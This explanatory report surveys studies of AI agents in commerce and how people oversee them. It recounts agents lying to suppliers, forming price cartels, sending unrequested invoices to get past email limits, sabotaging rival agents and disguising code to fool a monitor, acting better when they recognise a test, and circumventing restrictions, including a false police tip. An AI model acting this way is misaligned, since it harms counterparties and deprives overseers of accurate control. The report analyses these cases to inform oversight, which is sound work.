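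| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were the old supplier's prices. It also claimed to have dealt with the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok recorded in its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5 had also fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to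 refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

The most profitable model was the one that never lied, so the goal did not require lying. Since all the models had the same task, the differences between them must come largely from how their developers trained them. But these runs did not vary the instructions, so we can't tell how many of the lies an instruction not to lie would have prevented. An operator who wants honest bargaining should clearly ask for it and test whether the chosen model complies.

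### Real strangers, real invoices

The suppliers deceived in *Vending-Bench* are software, but Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which agents could reach the public. The company gave seven agents, each using a different model, $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payments company. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now," and the agents had 72 hours.

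Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for problems. It sent free reports to the owners of several projects and offered to sell them a fuller audit. When its email provider capped its messages, it paid for another, which temporarily blocked it. To get past these limits, Qwen then used Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 used the same method to get round its own email limit and billed strangers for $81.

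The two agents billed $12,431 in total, but Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice and halted the run after recipients complained about spam. The agents sent 2,797 emails altogether, including Grok's advertisements for a CV-writing service to people who had posted in a public thread for job seekers. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three a day. The seven businesses earned only $5, which Grok paid itself, and most of the agents were idle most of the time.

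This is a small demonstration by a company that benefits from the attention. Each model ran only once, so the demonstration is too limited to establish whether Qwen is generally worse than the five models that invoiced nobody, but it shows that agents will do to real people what they do to simulated ones. The instructions set no limits, and the models came up with the bad ideas, but Bottleneck Labs, as the operator, deserves most of the blame because it had seen "fairly destructive behavior" in an earlier trial and still gave the agents open access to strangers.

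Agents that do find paying customers still struggle to make a profit. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, run by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Together they had made 12 sales, and all 15 were losing money. The largest loss was $503, at a business that printed funeral programmes. Profits in a simulated vending business are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would earn in an open market, where it has to find its own customers.

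### Why undercutting stops paying

Competition normally keeps prices down because any seller can win customers by charging a little less. Pricing agents can keep prices high anyway, without being instructed to and even without communicating with each other.

Suppose two shops buy an item for $10. Each day 100 customers buy it from whichever shop is cheaper, as long as the price is no more than $16, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. If the shops traded for only one day, undercutting would drive the price down to about $10. But if they trade every day and both charge $16, each earns 50 × $6 = $300 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $15.99 gets all 100 customers and earns $599 that day. If its rival responds by selling at cost the next day, the undercutter earns nothing that day. Its two-day total is then $599, compared with $600 if it had kept its price at $16.

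A longer price war makes undercutting worse. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. If undercutting would set off a permanent price war, n sellers can keep the price high when, to a close approximation,

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For two sellers δ must be at least 1/2, and for eight it must be at least 7/8, because each of the eight has a smaller share of the market to lose by undercutting the others. Software makes the condition easier to meet. If a rival's agent checks prices every minute, an undercutter gets only a minute of extra sales before the rival responds, and hardly any seller values profit a minute from now less than profit now.

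Sellers can coordinate prices without an agreement if each sees the others' prices and expects them to react. Anthropic tested this with three to eight Claude agents that all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had warned the others in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

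Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers in perfect competition also end up charging the same price, just above cost. Anthropic calls the silent price matching collusion but does not say how far above wholesale the agents' prices settled, so the cost to buyers is unknown. The private agreements are clearer evidence of collusion, and competition law can deal with them more easily because they leave a record.

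Agreements between agents can also collapse. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a Vending-Bench game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched the $2.14. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement. Management replied to every message that it might or might not act, and it never did.

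Breaking the cartel agreement was profitable for Sol, at least at first, because Opus punished it so mildly. Sol won Opus's customers for a day, and once Opus matched its price, Sol earned only one cent less per bottle than under the agreement. Customers saved that same cent but still paid 64 cents above cost, because the sellers stopped undercutting each other straight away.

Nobody told these agents to fix prices, and the only fault in their instructions was a missing limit. The operator made collusion easy by letting rivals email one another and using managers who never intervened. But training a model differently can evidently reduce collusion. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so developers can't assume that removing one kind of misconduct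 removes the others.

### When agents get in each other's way

Agents can do harm when their principals unknowingly give them conflicting goals. Anthropic tested models by putting three copies of each on a shared software project and telling each copy to rewrite the project in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as a rival's. One agent planned to make its version report that it was written in the rival's language, so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

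Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. If so, better strategic reasoning prevents some harm, because an agent has less reason to treat a rival as an enemy when it understands why the rival keeps undoing its work.

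Despite their strategic skill, the newer models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out before negotiating. The experimenters caused the conflict by giving contradictory orders, but the models chose to respond with sabotage. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the languages, and the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up their assigned tasks. This ended the conflict, but a user who needed the project in another language would have preferred the agents to stop and ask.

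In another of Anthropic's experiments, a group of agents flooded a shared computer system with requests without any of them being hostile. The system had limited capacity, and the agents began sending requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs in. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's behaviour made sense if the others held back, but similar agents in the same position tend to do the same thing at the same time. The operator could have prevented this by limiting how often each agent could send requests.

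A group of agents can also reason from worse information than a single agent would. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make choices, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Adding agents to check a plan therefore gives little protection if they all defer to what the group already believes.

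SIPRI applies similar reasoning to international security. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, two states' cyber agents escalate a contest, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did over a software project. In another, agents running a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens fail to coordinate on safety standards. Anthropic's experiment makes the cyber scenario somewhat more plausible, but its agents were copies of one company's models fighting over a piece of software, and a government would presumably watch a cyber operation more closely.

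The operator can also use several agents to cause harm deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that got past a model's safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among sub-agents. A safeguard that examines each request separately can miss a plan that is harmful only as a whole. This was misuse because the hackers supplied both the goal and the method of evasion, even though the models did the work.

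### What a simulation can show

No real person is harmed when a simulated supplier loses money, so a model might lie to one for the same reason that an honest person bluffs at poker. It might also behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is watching.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a good score for honesty may partly measure how well a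 model recognises a test.

Suspicion can also make a model worse at its job. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench. The model recalled details from the paper about the test and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as possible traps. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the test does include suppliers who cheat. The same caution might be sensible in a real business, or it might lose the owner money.

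A simulation is good evidence that a model is capable of a harmful step, and it allows models to be compared under the same conditions. It doesn't show how often the step would occur in ordinary work, because the designers decide how much temptation the agent faces. Vals AI chose a refund that no honest assistant could obtain, while most real refunds can be obtained honestly. The problem is worse for simulated conflicts between states. A model's threats in such an exercise may show how it reasons under pressure, but the exercise leaves out the people who would have to carry out the threats and suffer the consequences.

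Even small trials with real consequences are valuable, but they are hard to run responsibly on people who have not agreed to take part.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on outside servers by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The models also used link-shortening services to get past limits on which pages they could fetch. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world. Some involved American government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

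One case shows how a list of prohibitions can fail. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it came across a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

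Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. All three sources of harm contributed. The operator sent an agent to random live websites and took almost twelve weeks to report what the agent had done. The instructions listed forbidden actions but missed one. The model invented a witness, which no sensible reading of its task required.

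Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works round a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Qwen did the same when it used invoices to get past its email limit. Adding restrictions isn't enough to fix this, because a persistent agent will try to work round those too. The agent must also sometimes leave a task unfinished, and Anthropic says it is changing its training to make persistence less likely.

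Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three more serious incidents from earlier in the summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models, which showed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better containment would have kept the models off the internet, but it would not have changed what they were willing to do with access. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

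## How people can oversee strategic agents, and where oversight fails

A developer can run its tests offline, but an agent that buys things has to deal with strangers. Its principal can still add checks during the task. Suppose a café owner asks an agent to find a second-hand espresso machine for at most $2,000, delivered by the end of the month.

### From mandate to payment

The owner can start by giving the agent a prepaid card with $2,000 on it. This makes the budget a hard limit, because the card will decline a $2,100 payment however the agent interprets its instructions. A budget that exists only in the instructions is weaker, as shown by the buyers that overspent in the simulated shops.

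Hard limits mostly guard against careless delegation, and they also limit how much unintended harm an agent can do. An agent can easily get around a limit on a single channel. Qwen, for example, sent invoices instead when it reached its email cap. To guard against misuse, someone other than the principal, such as a bank or an email provider, has to set the limit.

In its first message, the agent tells the seller that it is an AI acting for a buyer. This disclosure protects the seller, who can then ask to deal with a person or keep a closer record. It also makes some misuse harder and gives people harmed by a careless principal someone to complain to. But fraudsters won't disclose this, and doing so may hurt an honest buyer, since a seller who knows they are dealing with an AI can try prompt injection.

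The haggling may take days, and most of it needs no human attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposed design for software built around agents, describes three ways to bring in a person when needed. The designers can write a rule in advance, for example that a person must look at any request to pay into a private account. The agent can ask when it is unsure, perhaps because the machine needs a power supply the café may not have. The program that coordinates the agents can also raise an alarm when it detects a pattern, such as 200 messages about one coffee machine. Pattern alarms are the most useful form of escalation against unintended harm, since each message may look harmless by itself. However, a program that monitors only one company's agents would miss rival companies' agents settling on the same high price.

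If the agent and the seller agree on $1,750, the deal should need the owner's approval before it becomes binding. The owner should see the price, the delivery date, and anything the agent promised or claimed during the negotiation. Approval mainly guards against carelessness, but it also gives the owner a chance to notice a lie told on their behalf.

The card company can then hold the money until the machine arrives, and the owner may be able to send the machine back. Being able to undo a deal limits the damage from all three routes to harm when the loss is money or goods. Nobody can take back a home address or a reservation price once the agent has revealed it, so the agent needs permission before revealing either.

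A full record of messages, payments and approvals lets someone examine the deal later. It is probably the best of these checks against misuse, because a court or the seller's lawyer can examine the record without depending on the principal's goodwill. A competition authority could also compare several companies' records and find collusion that no single company could see. Such records can be revealing, as Grok's notes about duplicate shipments were.

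People often call all of this keeping a "human in the loop", but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses narrower terms. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. It argues that approving every action is inherently impossible when an agent plans and acts across a long task. The café owner can be in the loop for the purchase and on the loop for the hundreds of searches and messages before it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, also argue that agents require more than a human in the loop. They discuss auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering the agent as it works.

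### What a review is worth

Approving one espresso machine is easy, but reviewing every deal an agent makes can cost more than it saves. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 deals a month, 2% of them are bad, and a bad deal costs the company $50 on average. The company loses 20 × $50 = $1,000 a month. If a review costs $2 of someone's time, reviewing every deal costs $2,000 a month and prevents at most $1,000 in losses.

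Losses usually concentrate in the larger deals. Say the largest tenth carries 70% of the loss, or $700. Reviewing those 100 deals costs $200, and a reviewer who catches half of the errors averts $350. The company comes out $150 ahead. In general, a review pays for itself when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the deal is bad, L is the loss if it is, d is the reviewer's chance of catching it, and c is the cost of the review. For a deal in the largest tenth, p × L averages $7, so a review with d = 0.5 is worth $3.50. For the other 900 deals it is worth about 17 cents. Even the targeted reviews stop paying if the reviewer catches fewer than about 29% of the errors, since $200 is 29% of $700.

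A counterpart that also reasons strategically can exploit a fixed threshold. A dishonest supplier who learns that nobody looks at orders below $5,000 will send orders for $4,900. Reviewing 50 of the smaller deals at random each month would cost another $100. If 2% of them are bad and the reviewer catches half, each review has a 1% chance of finding a problem. The chance of finding at least one is 39% in a month and 78% in three months. The savings from corrected deals alone would not cover the cost of these reviews, but a single discovery may expose a fault in every copy of the agent.

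So far the sum includes only the company's own losses. Suppose that in another 2% of deals, of all sizes, the agent orders custom-made goods and then cancels. Each cancellation costs a supplier $300 and gains the company nothing. Reviewing the 900 smaller deals would cost the company $1,800. If the reviews caught half of the errors, they would save the company $150 and its suppliers $2,700. The total savings would exceed the cost, but the company would lose money. A manager who correctly calculates only the company's costs and savings will therefore oversee too little, without being careless or wishing anyone harm.

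A company has even less incentive to pay for review when its agent's lies save it money. If the agent invents a rival quote and gets $300 off, a reviewer who catches the lie costs the company $2 for the review plus the $300 discount. Damage to the company's reputation may change this calculation, but only if suppliers find out. To align the company's incentives with the interests of everyone affected, someone has to make it pay for the harm it causes others, which is mainly a job for the law.

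### Advisers, coaches and delegates

The review sum also assumes that a human check never makes a good deal worse. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how people bargain with different amounts of control over the same AI. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

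Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate moved for the player, who could read its reasoning but not veto the move. Players could ignore the help on any turn. The gains below are shares of the most a group could have made by trading perfectly.

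| Help available | Share of possible gains | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

People liked the adviser best, but it barely improved their results. Groups with the delegate did best, though the evidence is only suggestive. Their gain over unaided groups would be statistically significant as a single comparison (p = 0.034) but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The unaided groups also came from an earlier experiment.

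Zhu, Thain and colleagues' explanation is that people trade too cautiously. Unaided players tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that left both sides better off. The adviser ran on the same model as the delegate, but players changed about 29% of the offers they requested from it. With the coach, they kept their own first offer 70% of the time. Players who never let the delegate make an offer also seemed to gain, because they received better offers from players who did, though that result could also be due to chance.

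This is a real drawback of human control, separate from the time it takes, but the experiment was almost certain to show the drawback without the benefit. Every chip had an exact value, so no agent could misjudge what its user wanted, as the agent that bought a duplicate snowboard did. The players could not write to each other, so no agent could lie or leak a secret. In such a game, a person who overrules an agent can do little except make a good offer worse.

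The players' caution was also reasonable given what they knew, since the researchers deliberately did not mention in the instructions that the agent bargained better than people. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest showing users how confident the model is, or giving them a "veto window", in which the delegate's move goes ahead unless the user objects in time.

### When the reviewer adopts the agent's view

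A reviewer can also fail by agreeing too readily. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or end it.

Along the way, the analysts faced four choices with no single right answer, such as whether to measure a farm's productivity by its yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip the analysts did not know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other one.

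They chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so the figure needs some unpacking. Suppose the agent's lean settled a share s of the decisions, and the analysts made the rest independently. They would still match the coin in half of the rest, so

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86

which gives s = 0.72. In effect, a coin flip settled nearly three quarters of the experts' choices.

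Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody guessed that someone had assigned the agent its opinions, according to a German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026). In 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time.

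The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's lean on that question shifted the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore steer a conclusion through the smaller choices that lead to it.

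Both options were defensible, so the analysts made no mistake by following the agent. It can be sensible for someone with no strong view to accept a reasonable suggestion. Their work also seems to have been better than that of analysts without the agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, against 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

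The trial undermines the claim that a human signature shows independent judgement. A café owner choosing between $1,750 with a warranty and $1,600 without one is in much the same position as the analysts. If the agent presents the warranty as the obvious choice, the owner will probably agree and later remember the decision as their own. A company that sells shopping agents could exploit this by giving them a hidden preference for its business partners, and every customer would approve the result. A second reviewer might not help much. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together miss a quarter, but if both have read the same persuasive summary, they may miss the same half.

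The trial was limited to one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The agent was also told to take sides. Ordinary agents usually aren't, but they may still have leanings. Cornelißen reports that an agent with no assigned opinions made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use that agent, their agreement will look like a consensus of experts.

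### When there is an error to catch

Reviewers can miss an agent's mistake even when it is plain. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), people who had decided to cancel something wrote the letter with an AI, and for 60 of them the AI substituted a letter that only suspended it. Forty-five sent the substitute, seven sent a real cancellation and eight sent nothing. When the AI did as it was told, 88% sent a real cancellation. Some of the 45 may have changed their minds, because the researchers asked about intentions only after the letters had gone. Even so, review failed most of the time in a setting very close to the approval step that is supposed to protect the café owner.

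Training does not reliably solve the problem. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%, so they resisted some of the bad advice but far from all of it. Only six volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. The AI failed more suddenly than most real systems would, and 38% of the physicians were still in training.

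Effort does not guarantee good oversight either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. Similarly, the café owner might check the price, the photographs and the delivery date, but not whether the seller owns the machine.

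People also take shortcuts when they decide what an agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of 115 software practitioners, found that they relied more on rules of thumb, such as how risky or familiar a task seemed, than on a full assessment of what the agent was about to do. They adjusted their oversight to the agent's past reliability and to time pressure. Checking less after an agent has performed well is sensible if its future work resembles its past work, but dangerous if a counterpart is waiting for the principal to stop checking.

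Distrusting AI may not make reviewers better at correcting its mistakes. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which Greek teachers all saw the same student work with the same deliberately wrong grade. Some believed a colleague had given the grade, and others believed an AI had. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers were more likely to let an overly harsh grade stand if they thought it came from the AI.

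### Helping reviewers to disagree

One remedy is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the agent's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts earlier research which found that this reduces overreliance but that people prefer designs without it. In the heart-sound study, it did not improve performance. When the AI was always wrong, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The technique is still worth trying for decisions like the warranty, where the person's own preferences matter, but it may not help.

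Explaining an AI's recommendations can backfire. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which people screened entries to a competition for social projects. Recommendations alone improved their decisions, but recommendations with a written explanation made them more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions. An AI can also steer people merely by listing options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians who were shown plans an AI suggested they consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, while unaided clinicians chose the same plans 15.6% of the time. When the suggestions were poor, the figures were 17.8% and 1.8%.

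*Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes that an agent should state its "reversal condition", the circumstances in which its recommendation would change. For the espresso machine, the agent might write, "I chose the more expensive machine for its warranty. If you have someone who can repair it, I'd recommend the other, which is $150 cheaper." This is shorter than a full explanation, and it points the owner to the one thing the owner knows and the agent doesn't. The idea is promising but still needs to be tested on real reviewers.

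Companies can also reduce how much reviewers have to notice on their own. A program can compare the final contract with the mandate and highlight every difference. This might have stopped many of the 45 people who sent the wrong letter. A company can also test its reviewers by adding invented bad deals to the queue and counting how many they catch. In the example above, if they catch fewer than 29%, the company should change the process or stop paying for the reviews.

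### Signed mandates and check-ins

Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should represent a person in a negotiation, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article that relays Financial Times reporting. The company reportedly wants to know how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. One idea it has explored is a document, much like a power of attorney, that the user signs to confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow. These ideas are still under discussion, and the account rests on anonymous sources. Anthropic declined to comment.

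A signed mandate would settle some arguments about what the principal had authorised, and would make careless principals think about limits before the agent starts. But people often sign documents they haven't read, and a mandate will omit any preference that nobody asked about. Anthropic's researchers have suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client, along with a form of certification like the licensing exams that human brokers must pass. Testing an agent's understanding would address the problem in Project Swap, where agents put two in every five pairs of books in the wrong order.

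Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check in during a negotiation, Colliander reports. A sensible rule would have the agent ask when

chance that the answer changes the plan × what the change is worth > cost of interrupting

If there is a 10% chance that the buyer already owns a $150 snowboard, an agent that asks before buying it saves $15 on average, which justifies a ten-second question. Asking whether to offer $62 or $63 for a bicycle is never worthwhile, because only $1 is at stake. Asking too many questions also weakens oversight, because people who have said yes 30 times stop reading. The right number of check-ins therefore depends on the purchase, and is higher for a house than for a lamp.

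An agent also needs to be suspicious enough of other agents without becoming paranoid. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 counterparts are dishonest, and an agent correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 dishonest counterparts and 98 honest ones. If it walked away from everyone it flagged, most of the deals it abandoned would be good ones. It would do better to run a simple check, such as confirming the counterpart's identity through a separate channel, and to bring in a person only if that check fails.

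Some evidence suggests that an agent can look after its counterpart's interests and still do nearly as well for its principal. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus gained six times as much. But the agents were acting for colleagues swapping free books, and a considerate agent might lose far more to a counterpart set on exploiting it.

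### Stopping an agent mid-task

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). The comparison is useful because companies don't rely on an employee's good character alone, since they can also cancel the employee's key card.

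A reliable way to stop a bargaining agent has to cut off its access to email and money from outside the agent, because an agent that works around restrictions might also work around a written order to stop. If the agent has open offers with 40 suppliers when somebody halts it, all 40 may still accept, so the person halting it also needs a list of those offers and a way to withdraw them.

Stopping an agent can help with all three routes to harm, but only if somebody notices the harm in time and wants to end it. Bottleneck Labs halted its agents after strangers complained about spam. The participants in Project Deal who got worse terms did not notice, so they would have had no reason to stop the agents. If the principal intends the harm, someone else has to be able to stop the agent, such as the company that hosts the model or the bank that moves the money.

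### Does oversight remove the point of using agents?

Every check by a person takes time, and speed is much of what companies pay for. That is a good reason not to review everything, which can cost $2,000 to avert $1,000 in losses, but a weaker reason to oppose oversight in general, because some checks are much faster than others. A spending limit or an automatic comparison with the mandate takes a fraction of a second. Approval by a person may take an hour, but the delay matters only if the deal would disappear in the meantime, and a seller of used espresso machines can usually wait. Needing approval can also help the agent negotiate. Like a car salesman who has to ask his manager, an agent that truthfully says it can't go above $1,800 without the owner's consent has a reason not to concede.

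A 24-hour veto window makes the seller wait while the buyer remains free to back out, and sellers will charge for that or refuse it. The deference trial also gives reason to doubt that people would use their veto often.

A fast agent also doesn't help people who won't delegate to it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants turned down AI help in 12% of choices when the AI would only advise, 27% when it would write a draft and 38% when it would act for them. The 27% figure is less comparable because the drafting tasks involved different situations. In the chip-trading game, players with a delegate used it for less than half of their offers, even though it bargained better than they did. Visible controls might persuade more people to delegate, so a slower agent with those controls could do more good than a faster one that people don't trust.

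The objection is hardest to answer when an agent is useful only because it reacts immediately. A shop whose agent changes prices every minute can't approve each change, but it can set a price range in advance and have a program pause the agent if a price falls outside it. That would stop the agent from selling a $500 coffee machine for $5, but two rival shops' agents could still keep prices high together within their ranges. Someone would probably have to compare both shops' records afterwards to discover this.

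## What researchers and AI companies decide to release

Checks on an agent's work apply once someone is using the agent, but its developers decide before then which parts of their own work to release. They can publish a paper without code, publish code without a trained model, or offer the model only through a service they run. Each choice leaves a different amount of work for someone who wants to misuse the result.

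| Release | What it saves a would-be misuser | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Finding out which methods work | Correct it |
| Code | Programming and debugging | Stop maintaining it |
| Training data or game generators | Collecting or inventing examples | Nothing about existing copies |
| Checkpoint | The training itself | Nothing about existing copies |
| Hosted access | Training and hardware | Refuse requests, close accounts |
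| Finished product | Connecting the model to email, payments and so on | The same, if it runs on the developer's servers |

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a trained model's parameters. Anyone who downloads one can run it, copy it and train it further without the developer knowing. With hosted access, the parameters stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can police the model's use to some extent. This policing can fail, as the hackers who split their campaign among several sub-agents showed.

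Even a paper can contain prompts that are ready to use. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 simulated purchases, taxi rides, meal orders and flat rentals. Before each message, an agent had to write private notes estimating the other side's reservation price, guessing its tactics and setting out a plan. The paper prints the prompts. On a sample of 32 tasks, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 20.3 out of 100 without the notes and 24.5 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hosted model from Google, scored 42.6 with the same notes. Switching to the better model therefore raised the score about four times as much as adding the notes did. The score rewards deals that suit both sides, so it measures general bargaining ability more than skill at exploiting people.

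Research meant for defence can also help an attacker. *DECOR* (2026) presents a method for detecting manipulation in a model's text, and acknowledges that someone could train a model to manipulate people while avoiding the signs it looks for. Such a person might use a reward like

reward = how far the listener moved − λ × manipulation detected

where a large λ teaches the model either to stop manipulating or to do it in ways the detector misses. *DECOR* replies that communication researchers had already documented these patterns of manipulation. That is a good defence of publishing the list of tactics. It is a weaker defence of an automatic detector, because a textbook can't grade a million messages overnight.

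### Withholding a model that anyone can rebuild

Nie and colleagues released their code and game generators, but no trained checkpoints or tool for ordinary users, "to limit release risk". This probably did not prevent much.

Their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, is public. They trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters attached to the unchanged model. The adapter has 58.2 million parameters, 0.65% of the total, and would take up about 116 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training ran for 2,000 steps on a single graphics processor and took about 4 hours with imitation or 14 hours with the reward method. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, training would cost about $8 with imitation or about $28 with the reward method.

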